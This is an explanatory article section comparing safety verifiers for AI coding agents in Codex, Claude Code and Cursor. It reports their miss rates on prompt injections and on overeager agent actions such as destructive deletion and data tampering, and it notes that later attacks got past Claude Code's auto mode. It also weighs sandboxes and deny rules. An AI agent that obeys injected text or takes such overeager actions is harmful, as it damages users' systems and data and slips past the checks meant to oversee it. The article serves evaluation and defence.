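Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. Some of those denials may have been correct, since people approve requests so readily. On artificial cases, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections involving three kinds of attack. Across all the kinds of attack that OpenAI tested, including destructive deletion and data tampering, it missed 9.8%, though OpenAI considers many of the extra misses too minor to block.

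Anthropic commissioned a test of both products from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. It ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using versions from July 2026:

| Agent | Successful attacks with the permission checks off | Successful attacks with the model check on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code, average | 0.09% | 0% |

For Codex, successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720. Auto-review may not account for the whole drop, because the comparison setting, Full Access, also removes the sandbox. For Claude, the 0.09% success rate without auto mode is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The zero successes with auto mode are mainly evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks without it.

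The comparison between the companies also has problems. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid for the test. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so none was adapted to the models or verifiers in the test. Both agents used the same substitute browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

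Later tests showed that zero successes in a fixed set of attacks doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes these tests, which the researcher Rehberger published on 26 August 2026. Attacks from outside the commissioned set succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs. Five runs are far too few to estimate the success rate, but they show that it isn't zero.

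Apollo Research, a safety company, ran a different kind of test for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the verifier against some of them, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms.

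### A verifier that can open files

Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, also calls its check Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that nobody can judge a command that runs a script without knowing what the script contains. Their verifier can therefore search and read the project's files before it decides. Claude Code's verifier has the script's contents only if the agent wrote them in an earlier tool call. Reading the files gives Cursor's verifier better evidence but also exposes it to any text planted in them.

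Cursor's verifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures measure how much the verifier disrupts users. Cursor doesn't report what share of unsafe actions the verifier misses, so its safety benefit is unknown.

Gomes and McPeak's testing method is worth copying, though. They ran the same case several times to find unstable verdicts. If the verifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the policy or the prompt was unclear. The shop could run the same test on its labelled drafts before paying for more labels.

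### Fixed limits around the model

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, argues that protections against prompt injection shouldn't rely on AI, partly because it is non-deterministic and can give different verdicts on the same input. He wants coding agents to run in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules.

Repeatability alone wouldn't be enough, because a verifier that always missed the same 17% of dangerous actions would be perfectly repeatable and easier for an attacker to exploit. The main advantage of a sandbox is that a blocked connection stays blocked however persuasive the request is. But a sandbox can't determine whether "clean up old branches" included the shared ones. A system that has to both block connections and interpret instructions needs a sandbox and a verifier.

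OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the check is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and should complement good sandbox design. The check covers only requests to cross a boundary, so it can't catch harm done inside the sandbox. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly warned that the verifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment, and recommended isolated environments. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though auto mode is now the default.

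Claude Code has deny rules for actions that must never happen, and these rules run before the verifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, they apply even in the mode that skips permission requests. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule matching the start of a command can miss the same command written differently, and recommends a program that inspects the full text.
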